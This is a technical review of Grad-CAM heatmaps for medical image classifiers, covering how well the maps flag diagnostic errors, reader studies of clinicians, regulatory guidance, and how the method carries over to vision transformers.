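| Finding | Concentration | Correct at hospital A | Correct at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 1.8 | 30% | 70% |
| Hazy lung | 1.4 | 40% | 30% |

The more concentrated maps go with the less reliable finding at hospital A but with the more reliable one at hospital B. Within each finding, the maps are identical, so they cannot be used to tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

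Chapagai and colleagues think this explains much of their reversal. When they analysed each finding separately, DenseNet-121's median AUROC for the heatmap was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both close to chance. They also mention differences in the X-rays and labels. Some of the "false" positives at the NIH may be real disease that the labels mined from reports missed, and their heatmaps would look like those of correct findings.

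Refitting the warning system with labels from each site did not significantly improve the detection of false positives, but it did help with missed findings, raising the AUROC by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the ViT at Stanford. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than correct negatives, probably because the network detected some evidence of the disease but too little to reach the cut-off. The researchers think a hospital would do better to use its labelled cases to adjust the cut-offs and confidence scores.

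They acknowledge that some findings were rare at the new sites, with only 10 lung lesions and 16 cases of pneumothorax at Stanford, and that they added the analyses of individual findings and the local refitting after the planned tests. They also acknowledge that they did not apply explanation methods designed for transformers and tested only one way of summarising a map.

Enrichment measures only whether the heat is on the chest, but a radiologist might notice that it is on the wrong lung, or on a rib when the diagnosis is fluid. Enrichment also doesn't distinguish a chest drain from the lung beneath it. The study is therefore strong evidence against a simple automatic check, but weaker evidence about what an expert could learn from the same maps, which Chapagai and colleagues did not ask radiologists to read.

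### The right place with the wrong label

Other studies also found reasonable maps for wrong diagnoses. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps from three networks on VinDr-CXR. When a network reported the wrong abnormality, its map still tended to highlight a real one. The maps placed 9.8 percent more of their total attribution on marked abnormalities than the study's chance baseline.

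If a network mistook fluid for pneumonia, its heatmap could still correctly highlight the fluid. A radiologist who checked only whether the highlighted area was abnormal would be reassured, because the map does not explain why the network called the fluid pneumonia.

Zain and colleagues also used the maps to divide missed findings into "attentive" and "blind" ones. For one network, a transformer, 51.4 percent of the misses were attentive, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. Even for correct diagnoses, at most 15.3 percent of the maps' total value fell inside the radiologists' boxes. The study used one image collection and excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis. Its DenseNet-121 maps also narrowly failed a randomisation test, so they may not reflect that network well.

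*Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (Dahes, 2025) presents a few Grad-CAM maps of breast X-rays in which networks missed cancers. One network confidently classified some cancers as normal, and its maps showed no relevant activity. Another classified cancers as benign although its maps were active. Dahes concludes that Grad-CAM shows where a network concentrates but not why it reaches a decision. These are selected examples, so they cannot show how often either pattern occurs.

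Heatmaps can also stay much the same while a network becomes less reliable. Chapagai and colleagues report that when Mamun and colleagues (2026) applied a classifier to new data in *Beyond Accuracy*, the share of the map inside the lungs remained largely stable, but calibration got worse. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the disease is present. If only half of the patients given a probability of 0.8 are ill, the network is badly calibrated, even if every heatmap falls on the lungs.

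### What a few plausible maps can support

Some recent papers still treat plausible maps as evidence that a network has avoided shortcuts. In *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images*, Monfared, Gharib and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on a collection of only 162 images. They printed Grad-CAM maps for the eight cancers with the highest predicted probabilities and the eight normal cases with the lowest, all correctly classified. In the cancer cases, the heat lay mostly over the central prostate and pelvis, which they took as support for the idea that the network had learned "clinically relevant imaging features rather than spurious correlations".

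The maps only weakly support that conclusion. Monfared and colleagues chose cases that the network had classified correctly and with the most confidence, which left out the images most likely to reveal a problem. They also note that most clinically significant prostate cancers arise in the outer part of the gland, so heat over its centre is not clearly in the right place. The researchers had sharpened some of the images with software. If they sharpened more images in one class than in the other, the network could have learned to tell the classes apart by texture, and a heatmap might not have shown it.

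The network's performance on a second collection gives more reason for doubt. Its AUROC was 0.905 on 33 held-out images from the original collection but 0.494, no better than chance, on 142 slices from the second. Monfared and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the collections, including scanners and file formats. That may be right, but we would also expect such a drop if the network had learned features peculiar to its training images.

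*Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM* (Zeng, Kalaycioglu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more careful view of Grad-CAM, calling it an "indirect plausibility check". The paper's network graded acne correctly in 93.5 percent of 448 test photographs, and its heatmaps mostly highlighted the cheeks, forehead and chin. The researchers treat these maps as only weak evidence that the network uses the right parts of the picture. They would count heat over hair or the background as a warning, even if the grade was correct.

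This approach requires less of the maps. If a map highlights the background, a developer can investigate that specifically, for example by replacing the background and running the network again. Heat over the cheeks has more possible explanations. Zeng and colleagues point out that lighting and the way a camera renders colour can bias acne grading, and both change the appearance of the skin itself. A network that graded redness caused by the camera could therefore produce the same map as one that graded the acne.

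## Clinicians reading with heatmaps

The automatic check that Chapagai and colleagues tested measured only whether the heat fell on the chest. A doctor knows much more, including where a disease usually appears and what else is wrong with the patient, and might catch errors that the check misses. Clinicians surveyed about heatmaps mostly have favourable opinions of them, but studies that measured how well clinicians diagnose with heatmaps mostly show little or no benefit from the heatmap itself.

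### Why heatmaps appeal to doctors

Radiologists already explain findings with arrows and circles on the image, and some of the scans they read show colours over grey anatomy. Heatmaps use these familiar conventions, so a doctor can look at one without learning any statistics. According to *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a 2026 review, researchers often use Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ because of their ease of visualisation.

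Suppliers can also easily add heatmaps to a finished product, because Grad-CAM needs only part of one extra backward pass and no retraining. A clinician can see at a glance whether the red patch covers the part of the lung that looks diseased, but this tests only whether the diagnosis seems plausible.

Selvaraju and colleagues expected the purpose of explanations to change as AI improves. While AI is much weaker than people, explanations help researchers find its failures. Once AI is about as good as people, explanations help users decide how far to trust it. If AI becomes much stronger, explanations could help it teach people. Developers of medical classifiers mostly offer heatmaps for the second of these purposes, to help doctors decide how far to trust a diagnosis. The original Grad-CAM paper included a test of trust.

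### The original tests on crowd workers

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two experiments with paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 43 workers saw explanation pictures made from photographs that contained two kinds of object, such as a cat and a dog, and had to say which of the two each picture was meant to explain. They were right 61.23 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 percent with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing would give 50 percent. Workers did better with Guided Grad-CAM, but they were still wrong more than a third of the time.

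The second experiment, on trust, used two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, and only photographs that both had classified correctly. For each photograph, 54 workers compared the two networks' explanations and rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). The average was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

Most of that preference for the better network was therefore present without Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation's pictures hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights. The workers may have responded partly to how clear the outlines looked, which could differ between the two networks for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

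Neither experiment shows how well a doctor would do with heatmaps. The workers judged everyday objects that anyone can recognise, and they saw the sharp Guided Grad-CAM pictures rather than the coarse overlay common in medicine. In the trust experiment, they compared two networks that had both given the right answer, whereas a doctor usually has one network and needs to know whether its answer is right.

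### What clinicians say about the maps

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image classifiers. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 20 studies. Thirty-three studies involved ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias.

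Clinicians' opinions were mostly positive. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured whether clinicians understood the explanations, 25 reported a benefit, and 24 of 33 reported a benefit for trust. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, meaning whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice, and only two found a benefit. Both used special designs that made clinicians weigh similar cases or opposing evidence.

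A study of white blood cells shows how researchers can obtain such favourable opinions. Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, asked three pathologists who specialise in blood to rate Grad-CAM maps. Each rated 50 different maps, along with the original image and the network's predicted cell type and confidence. They gave scores from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

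| Statement | Mean score | Share scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The map focuses on relevant regions of the cell | 4.3 | 86% |
| The highlighted regions are clinically meaningful | 4.1 | 82% |
| The map is useful overall in clinical work | 4.0 | 78% |
| Seeing the map increases my trust in the prediction | 3.8 | 68% |
| The map provides enough information for a diagnosis | 3.6 | 62% |

The agreement with the last statement is worrying, because a heatmap contains no evidence about the patient beyond the image and the network's output. Mehmood and colleagues describe the maps as an indicator of plausibility and an aid to communication, and warn against treating them as proof of the network's reasoning.

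After scoring each map, the pathologist saw the correct cell type and said whether the map had changed their trust in the prediction. They reported more trust in 130 of 150 evaluations (86.7 percent). But they already knew whether the network was right, which it was in 135 cases. Learning that a prediction is correct is a good reason to trust it more, even without a heatmap. A comparison group that saw the predictions and correct answers but no maps could have separated the effect of the maps from the effect of learning the answers.

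The network was wrong in the other 15 cases. The paper reports that the pathologist's trust stayed the same or rose in six of them and fell in nine. These figures conflict with the overall results, in which trust fell in only two of 150 evaluations (1.3 percent). At least one of the figures must be wrong, so the study offers little evidence that the maps help experts spot errors.

The pathologists also estimated by eye how much each map overlapped the regions they would have examined, and put the overlap above 0.7 in 74.7 percent of cases. When Saporta and colleagues compared outlines drawn by radiologists, the highest average overlap between experts was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. Estimating overlap with the map in view is a much easier standard to meet, because the map can influence where viewers think they would have looked.

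Ud Din and colleagues describe a prostate MRI study in which ten radiologists rated several methods, including Grad-CAM, as hard to interpret and of no clinical use, mainly because the maps located lesions poorly. Other researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output and found that they often understood less than they thought, so clinicians' own reports of their understanding can be wrong.

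### Separating the heatmap from the advice

Doctors who receive a heatmap normally also receive the network's diagnosis. To measure what the heatmap adds, researchers need to compare doctors who have both with doctors who have only the diagnosis. Comparing doctors who have both with unaided doctors measures the combined effect of the diagnosis and the heatmap.

Heatmaps can appear much more helpful when compared with unaided reading than when compared with the AI's prediction alone. Ud Din and colleagues classify 23 of 34 studies as showing that explanations improved diagnosis. One of the 23 tested 35 neurosurgeons on 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent unaided, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with the prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap therefore added 0.8 percentage points, or about seven of 875 readings, which was not statistically significant.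 Of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation, 31 percent changed for the worse.

The table lists this study with four others from the same review. The last study used explanations that the researchers designed by hand, so Ud Din and colleagues discuss it but do not count it among their 51.

| Readers | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | SmoothGrad | No significant gain over the prediction alone |
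| 16 orthopaedists | Grad-CAM | No gain in accuracy |
| 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer | Increasingly detailed tumour maps | Accuracy fell as detail increased |
| 45 emergency doctors reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 | Grad-CAM | No change in diagnoses |
| 92 radiologists | Hand-designed heatmaps | No less reliance on wrong advice |

The emergency doctors used the software on real patients, which makes the result unusually relevant to practice. But they received the predictions and heatmaps together and ignored both, so the study cannot show how heatmaps affect doctors who take the advice seriously. Ud Din and colleagues also used Grad-CAM with real patients and found significantly better diagnosis across three centres, but they do not report how much of the improvement came from the heatmaps.

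How a heatmap is displayed may also affect accuracy. In one study with 16 clinicians, accuracy was higher with traditional colours and with maps from earlier layers, which have a finer grid. A finer map may be easier to read, but computing Grad-CAM at an earlier layer can introduce the averaging error that Draelos and Carin described.

### A biased model and 457 clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., *Journal of the American Medical Association*, December 2023) reports the most informative experiment. Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure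 or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

The participants first assessed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0 percent. They then assessed six patients with an AI model's predictions. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to see Grad-CAM heatmaps as well, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six patients, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three.

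The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| AI model | Heatmap | Change from baseline (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
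|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the standard model, the group with heatmaps gained 1.5 points more than the group without. Each group's gain is uncertain by about 2.4 points either way, so chance could easily explain this difference. With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, which was also not significant. The confidence interval for this recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study does not rule out that heatmaps prevent a good part of the harm.

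These heatmaps should have been easy to use. They appear to have been faithful, because they highlighted features related to the age the model was predicting, and they were implausible as explanations of pneumonia. Durak and colleagues had said that a doctor learns something useful from this combination. Jabbour told MDedge, a medical news site, that the team had meant the misplaced highlighting to be obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model when they saw it. A subtler shortcut, such as a chest drain lying over a collapsed lung, would be harder to spot.

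Jabbour's reasoning is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it means. Someone who does not know that a classifier can learn age from bones may see the spine highlighted and assume that the software has detected something subtle. The participants were not radiologists and were younger than average, and MDedge notes that other clinicians might understand the explanations better. The results therefore apply best to hospital staff who treat patients.

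### Other ways of pointing

Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, gave 116 dermatologists a more elaborate explanation. Their software listed the visible features behind its diagnosis, such as an irregular pattern of pigment, and used Grad-CAM to outline where it had found each one. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) was about 66 percent unaided, 72 percent with the AI's diagnosis and 73 percent with the explanation added, though the last increase was not statistically significant. The explanation did significantly increase their confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the software.

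*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two types of explanation for chest X-rays in a study of 220 doctors. Local explanations put a box around the important area of the patient's own X-ray, while global explanations showed similar X-rays from other patients. Neither type was a Grad-CAM map, but the box, like a heatmap, marks part of the image as important.

| AI advice | Doctors' accuracy with local explanation | Doctors' accuracy with global explanation |
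|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Doctors followed the advice faster when it came with a local explanation, whether or not the advice was correct. Taken at face value, the table shows that local explanations raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong, so they would improve accuracy overall if the advice were correct more than a quarter of the time. But with either explanation, doctors who received wrong advice were usually wrong themselves. Marking the area made the advice more persuasive but did not help doctors recognise when to reject it.

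Studies need to include wrong advice to show whether an explanation improves doctors' understanding or only makes them more likely to follow the AI. Suppose an explanation makes doctors agree with the AI in 90 percent of cases instead of 80, whether or not the AI is right. In a test where the AI is always right, their accuracy would rise by 10 points. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, as its authors acknowledge, so its positive result could reflect either effect.

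Two studies are more encouraging. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a 2025 study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from faces, compared participants who saw only predictions with others who also saw explanations. When the prediction was wrong, average confidence fell by 0.154 with the explanation and by 0.056 without it. When the prediction was right, confidence rose by 0.409 with the explanation and by 0.296 without it. Both differences favour explanations, but the standard errors were large, and accuracy followed similar trends in the two groups.

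*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested 85 healthcare workers on chest X-rays with saliency maps, written explanations, or both. Written explanations made participants rely too heavily on the AI, and adding saliency maps reduced this effect. A heatmap may therefore be useful as a check on fluent text, a more limited role than explaining a diagnosis on its own. The maps' value also depended on whether the explanations were accurate and whether their accuracy matched that of the AI's advice.

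Among radiologists, *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) found that Grad-CAM maps of a vision transformer improved neither sensitivity nor specificity.

### From 96.7 to 99.9 percent on lung CT

The lung cancer study by Nady and colleagues is an outlier. Three radiologists read 912 CT slices without heatmaps and then with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, which would reduce the errors of one radiologist reading every slice from about 30 to one. Reading time fell by about 25 percent. Nady and colleagues attribute both improvements to Grad-CAM.

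The design cannot support that conclusion, because the radiologists always read with heatmaps second. By then, they had already studied the same slices, which would make them faster and could make them more accurate even without the heatmaps. The 912 slices came from only 24 patients, so recognising one patient's tumour could also help with many images. Nady and colleagues do not describe a gap between the readings or a change in the order of the slices.

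The study also did not have radiologists read the slices with the network's prediction alone. The network missed seven cancers and raised no false alarms among the 912 slices, so a radiologist who could infer its answer from the heatmap and followed it would have been right 99.2 percent of the time. The heatmap could therefore have worked by passing on the answer, and a plain label might have done just as well. With so few wrong answers, the study could not test whether the maps helped radiologists reject bad advice.

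*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), which tested AI advice without heatmaps, did more to limit the effect of memory. Its clinicians waited three months between readings and saw the images in a new random order the second time. The reading with AI still came second, so practice or other changes over the three months could have contributed to any difference between the readings. A heatmap study could control for order by randomly assigning half of the readers to start with the heatmaps, and could isolate what the heatmaps add by including a group that sees only the predictions.

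### The dispute over explaining a finished network

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that heatmaps can falsely reassure doctors about individual patients. Even the hottest region of a map contains both useful and useless information, and the map does not show which of it the network used. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the network responded to whatever the doctor would have looked for. If the map highlights the lower lung, for example, the doctor may conclude that the network recognized pneumonia, although it may have responded to something else in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend relying instead on thorough testing of the software in different hospitals and groups of patients.

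The evidence from readers partly supports this argument. Heatmaps have not been a dependable warning, but participants in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did slightly better with them, even when the model was biased. However, that experiment used heatmaps that highlighted obviously wrong places, and Ghassemi and colleagues are most concerned about heatmaps that highlight the right place. The breast cancer study, in which accuracy fell as the tumour maps became more detailed, comes closer to the harm they describe.

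In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that an explanation produced by a separate method cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. She therefore recommends that developers build models whose own calculations people can follow. She also objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces much the same map for the label "husky" as for the label "flute".

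The first argument applies only partly to Grad-CAM. For a network with a pooling head, the unrectified map divides up the score exactly, so it is not an approximation of the last step. But the convolutional layers before that step remain opaque, and the second objection matters there.

Wienholt and colleagues' MedicalPatchNet was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network, so Rudin's alternative can work on X-rays. In dentistry, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 review, favors software that outlines the bone and measures how much has been lost. A dentist would take the same measurement and can correct the outline if it is wrong. A dentist can't correct a heatmap this way, because moving the red patch would not change the diagnosis.

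But a model that people can follow may still persuade them when it is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study with six clinicians in which explanations based on named attributes and typical examples increased confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. They see more promise in explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives. One such method presents evidence for and against a diagnosis, and another shows similar past cases. These methods improved accuracy in studies with 10 and 16 clinicians, which are too small to be conclusive.

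Heatmaps are easier to defend for auditing a model than for justifying one patient's diagnosis. A misleading map wastes some of the developer's time in an audit, but in a diagnosis it could lead to the wrong treatment. A developer can look through hundreds of maps, notice a pattern and test it by changing the images or counting cases, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with their classifier of doctors and nurses. Ghassemi and colleagues also accept explanations for auditing.

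Heatmaps are harder to justify for teaching. One pathologist in Mehmood and colleagues' study commented that the maps would help a junior colleague learn where to focus. That is reasonable if an expert has already chosen maps that highlight the right features, but a trainee using the software alone is less able than an expert to recognise when a map highlights the wrong area.

Heatmaps can also help people communicate, for instance by directing a colleague to a region that deserves a second look. This can work even if the map doesn't accurately reflect how the network reached its output, as long as the region is worth checking. The doctor still has to examine the whole image, because the ReLU and the rescaling can hide evidence, and a disease the network missed may leave no heat.

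### What guidance and law ask for

*FUTURE-AI* (2025), an international expert guideline for healthcare AI, includes explainability among its six principles. It recommends that developers ask the intended users whether they need explanations and what kind, then evaluate the explanations with those users, including whether they are correct and how they affect the users. Grad-CAM maps could help meet this recommendation, but a few attractive examples in a paper would not be enough, and opinion surveys would cover only part of the effect on users.

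Medical device regulators put more emphasis on information about the whole product. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The agencies ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, as well as its logic when that is available. A heatmap doesn't show how well the device performs, and it shows only part of the logic because it doesn't identify which property of the highlighted region affected the score.

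According to the University of Michigan's account of a study by Jabbour and colleagues, regulators hope that clinicians will review a model's reasoning and catch its mistakes. The study tested this with heatmaps and found that they gave no significant protection against those mistakes. A manufacturer that relies on doctors to notice errors would therefore need evidence that they do so with its own software and display.

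The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Such a system must be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The people overseeing it must be able to override it and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

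The EU AI Act mentions interpretation tools as a way to help the people in charge of oversight, but it does not prescribe heatmaps or any other explanation method. A heatmap could serve as such a tool if the instructions explained what its colours mean and what it leaves out. The heatmap would not by itself satisfy the Act's duty on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A manufacturer could make a stronger case with a reader study that included wrong predictions and measured how often doctors rejected them with and without the heatmap.

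## Grad-CAM outside convolutional networks

Instructions for reading a heatmap's colours have to fit the network that produced it. Most of the classifiers described so far are CNNs, but many newer ones are vision transformers (ViTs), and common software will draw Grad-CAM maps for those too. Grad-CAM's formula does not refer to convolution, although the method is generally thought of as being only for convolutional networks.

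### What the method needs

Grad-CAM needs a score with a gradient and a layer whose cells still correspond to places in the image. Almost any neural network has the gradient. Convolution preserves the correspondence because a filter computes each cell from a small neighbourhood around the same position in the previous grid. Even after many layers, the pixels near that position usually influence the cell most.

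A common transformer, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of 768 numbers, called a token. It adds one more token, the class token, which belongs to no patch. In every layer, each token $i$ collects information from all the tokens through attention:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

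The network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from each token. The queries and keys have length $d$. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ for each token add up to 1. The network then adds $o_i$ to the token's existing content, a step called a skip connection.

The skip connection helps keep a token tied to its patch by carrying its old content forward. But the attention formula gives nearby patches no extra weight. Even in the first layer, a token over the left lung can take in information from the right lung or from a letter in the corner of the film. Any match between a token's content and its place is something the network happens to learn, whereas the design of a CNN encourages it.

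### Where the gradient disappears

The original ViT computes the diagnosis score from the class token alone. Changing a patch token after the last block of layers does not affect the score, so the score's gradient with respect to the patch tokens is zero there and a Grad-CAM map computed at that point is blank.

The usual remedy, which Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, also use, is to take the patch tokens just before the last attention layer, where the class token has yet to read them. If $T_{p,k}$ is the $k$-th number in the token of patch $p$, and there are $N$ patches, then

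$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial T_{p,k}}, \qquad L_c(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k\, T_{p,k}\Big)$$

The software leaves out the class token, arranges the 196 values in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges it as before.

This is the ordinary Grad-CAM formula, and averaging the gradients can cause the same error as in a CNN that flattens its final grid. Suppose that there are two patches, that each token is a single number which also serves as its value, and that the score is simply what the class token collects from them:

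| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 4 |
| Attention from the class token | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to the score | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 2 |

With the attention weights held fixed, the gradients are 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5, so the map is brightest at patch 2 although the class token mostly read patch 1. (In a real transformer, changing a token also changes the attention weights, which adds another term to the gradient.)

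The map can also miss evidence altogether. ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, so the class token has already taken in information from the patches 11 times before the last block. That information reaches the score through the class token, which the map excludes. If the class token held enough information to determine a pneumothorax diagnosis by the eighth block, the map would still show only the patches' effect through the last block. Unlike in a CNN with a pooling head, the map's values therefore need not add up to the score.

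In a second adaptation, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) applies Grad-CAM to the attention weights of the last layer instead of the tokens. A transformer computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, called heads, and this version treats each head as a feature map. "Grad-CAM on a ViT" in a paper could refer to either version, and the two can highlight different patches.

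Grad-CAM software can run on vision transformers (ViTs) as well as convolutional networks. But the heatmap is less reliable as an explanation in a ViT, because the reasons for trusting a cell's position and its share of the score are both weaker.

### Transformers that keep a grid

Several later transformers have no class token. Swin, for example, computes attention inside small windows that shift between layers. It merges neighbouring patches until a 224-pixel image becomes a 7 by 7 grid, then averages the grid and applies one linear layer. If the user takes the feature maps after the last normalisation step, the head is the same as DenseNet-121's, and the unrectified map again sums to the score minus its bias.

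That makes the arithmetic work again, but it doesn't restore the link between a cell and a place in the image. In the usual Swin for images of this size, a window is seven cells wide, which is enough to cover the entire grid at the final stage, so every cell can draw on information from every other. The map then shows exactly which cells produced the score, but not where in the X-ray the information in those cells came from.

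### Following the attention instead

The attention weights that a transformer computes can be displayed directly, but Eshghi and colleagues warn that a token can receive high attention without being important for the class. Attention rollout, an early method, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information reached the class token. It produces the same map for an image whichever diagnosis the user asks about, and it does not distinguish evidence for a disease from evidence against it.

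The 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues adds the missing class information. For each layer it multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads:

$$\bar{A} = \mathrm{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^{+}\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

$R$ is a table of how much each token depends on each other token. It starts as the identity matrix, where each token depends only on itself, and the method updates it layer by layer. The class token's row of the final table has one number per patch, and these numbers form the heatmap.

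In the two-patch example, the gradients with respect to the attention weights are the values, 2 and 4. Multiplying them by the weights, 0.9 and 0.1, gives the true contributions, 1.8 and 0.4. The method also covers every layer, so it can show evidence that the class token collected in early layers. But it is no longer exact with several heads and layers. If one head contributes +3 from a patch and another contributes −3, the average after removing negatives is 1.5, although the two cancel in the score. The method also treats the attention weights as given, so it doesn't show which features made the class token attend to a patch.

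Relevance propagation starts from the score and passes it backwards, dividing it at each step among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For a layer with inputs $x_j$ and weights $w_{ji}$, the basic rule is

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'i}}\, R_i$$

so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Attention complicates this because its output is a product of two things the network computed, the attention weight and the value, and both deserve some of the credit. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, showed that the standard rule generally fails to preserve the total at such products, and rescaled the results to correct it.

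AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, instead splits the relevance evenly between the value and the attention. In the example, patch 1's contribution of 1.8 becomes 0.9 for its value and 0.9 for the attention it received. According to Nishankar and colleagues, the method then replaces the softmax with its tangent at the current input and passes the attention's half back to the queries and keys. It can therefore assign relevance to the features that attracted the class token's attention, whereas the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues leaves them out. The even split is a convention, and keeping the total constant does not prove that it is right.

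Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026) also argue that Grad-CAM and rollout often mislead on ViTs. Their alternative, FocusViT, combines gradient-weighted attention from several layers and uses a measure of faithfulness to set the mix.

### Does a good method for CNNs stay good?

Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 explanation methods on eight networks, using 1,000 everyday photographs. They computed the hit rate against a box around the object. The boxes were so large that a random point would fall inside about 61 percent of the time, so they also measured the share of a map's heat inside the object's exact outline, where a random map would score 0.18. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

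| Network | Hit rate (box) | Share of heat inside the outline |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| MobileViT-v2 (part convolution) | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

Grad-CAM located objects almost as well on the plain ViT as on the CNN, although its use there is less well justified. It failed on EfficientViT, which replaces ordinary attention with a "linear" form that needs less computation. EfficientViT keeps a 7 by 7 grid, so a grid alone is evidently not enough for Grad-CAM to work. Nishankar and colleagues think linear attention spreads information too evenly over the image. In 20 photographs, the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much from place to place as Swin's. This fits their explanation,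 but the networks also differ in size and other design choices.

The methods' rankings by hit rate had an average correlation of 0.35 between two networks, and 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT. The hit rate of Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16, which is worse than picking a random point. I would not read too much into the exact correlations, because eight of the 11 methods that run on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 there, so their order depends on tiny differences.

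*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) reports only minor differences between its average rankings for CNNs and for transformers. The rankings cover faithfulness, robustness and complexity but not localisation, so both results can be right. On everyday photographs, *COSE* (2023) scored explanations of transformers higher overall than those of CNNs, although CAM-family maps were slightly more consistent on CNNs.

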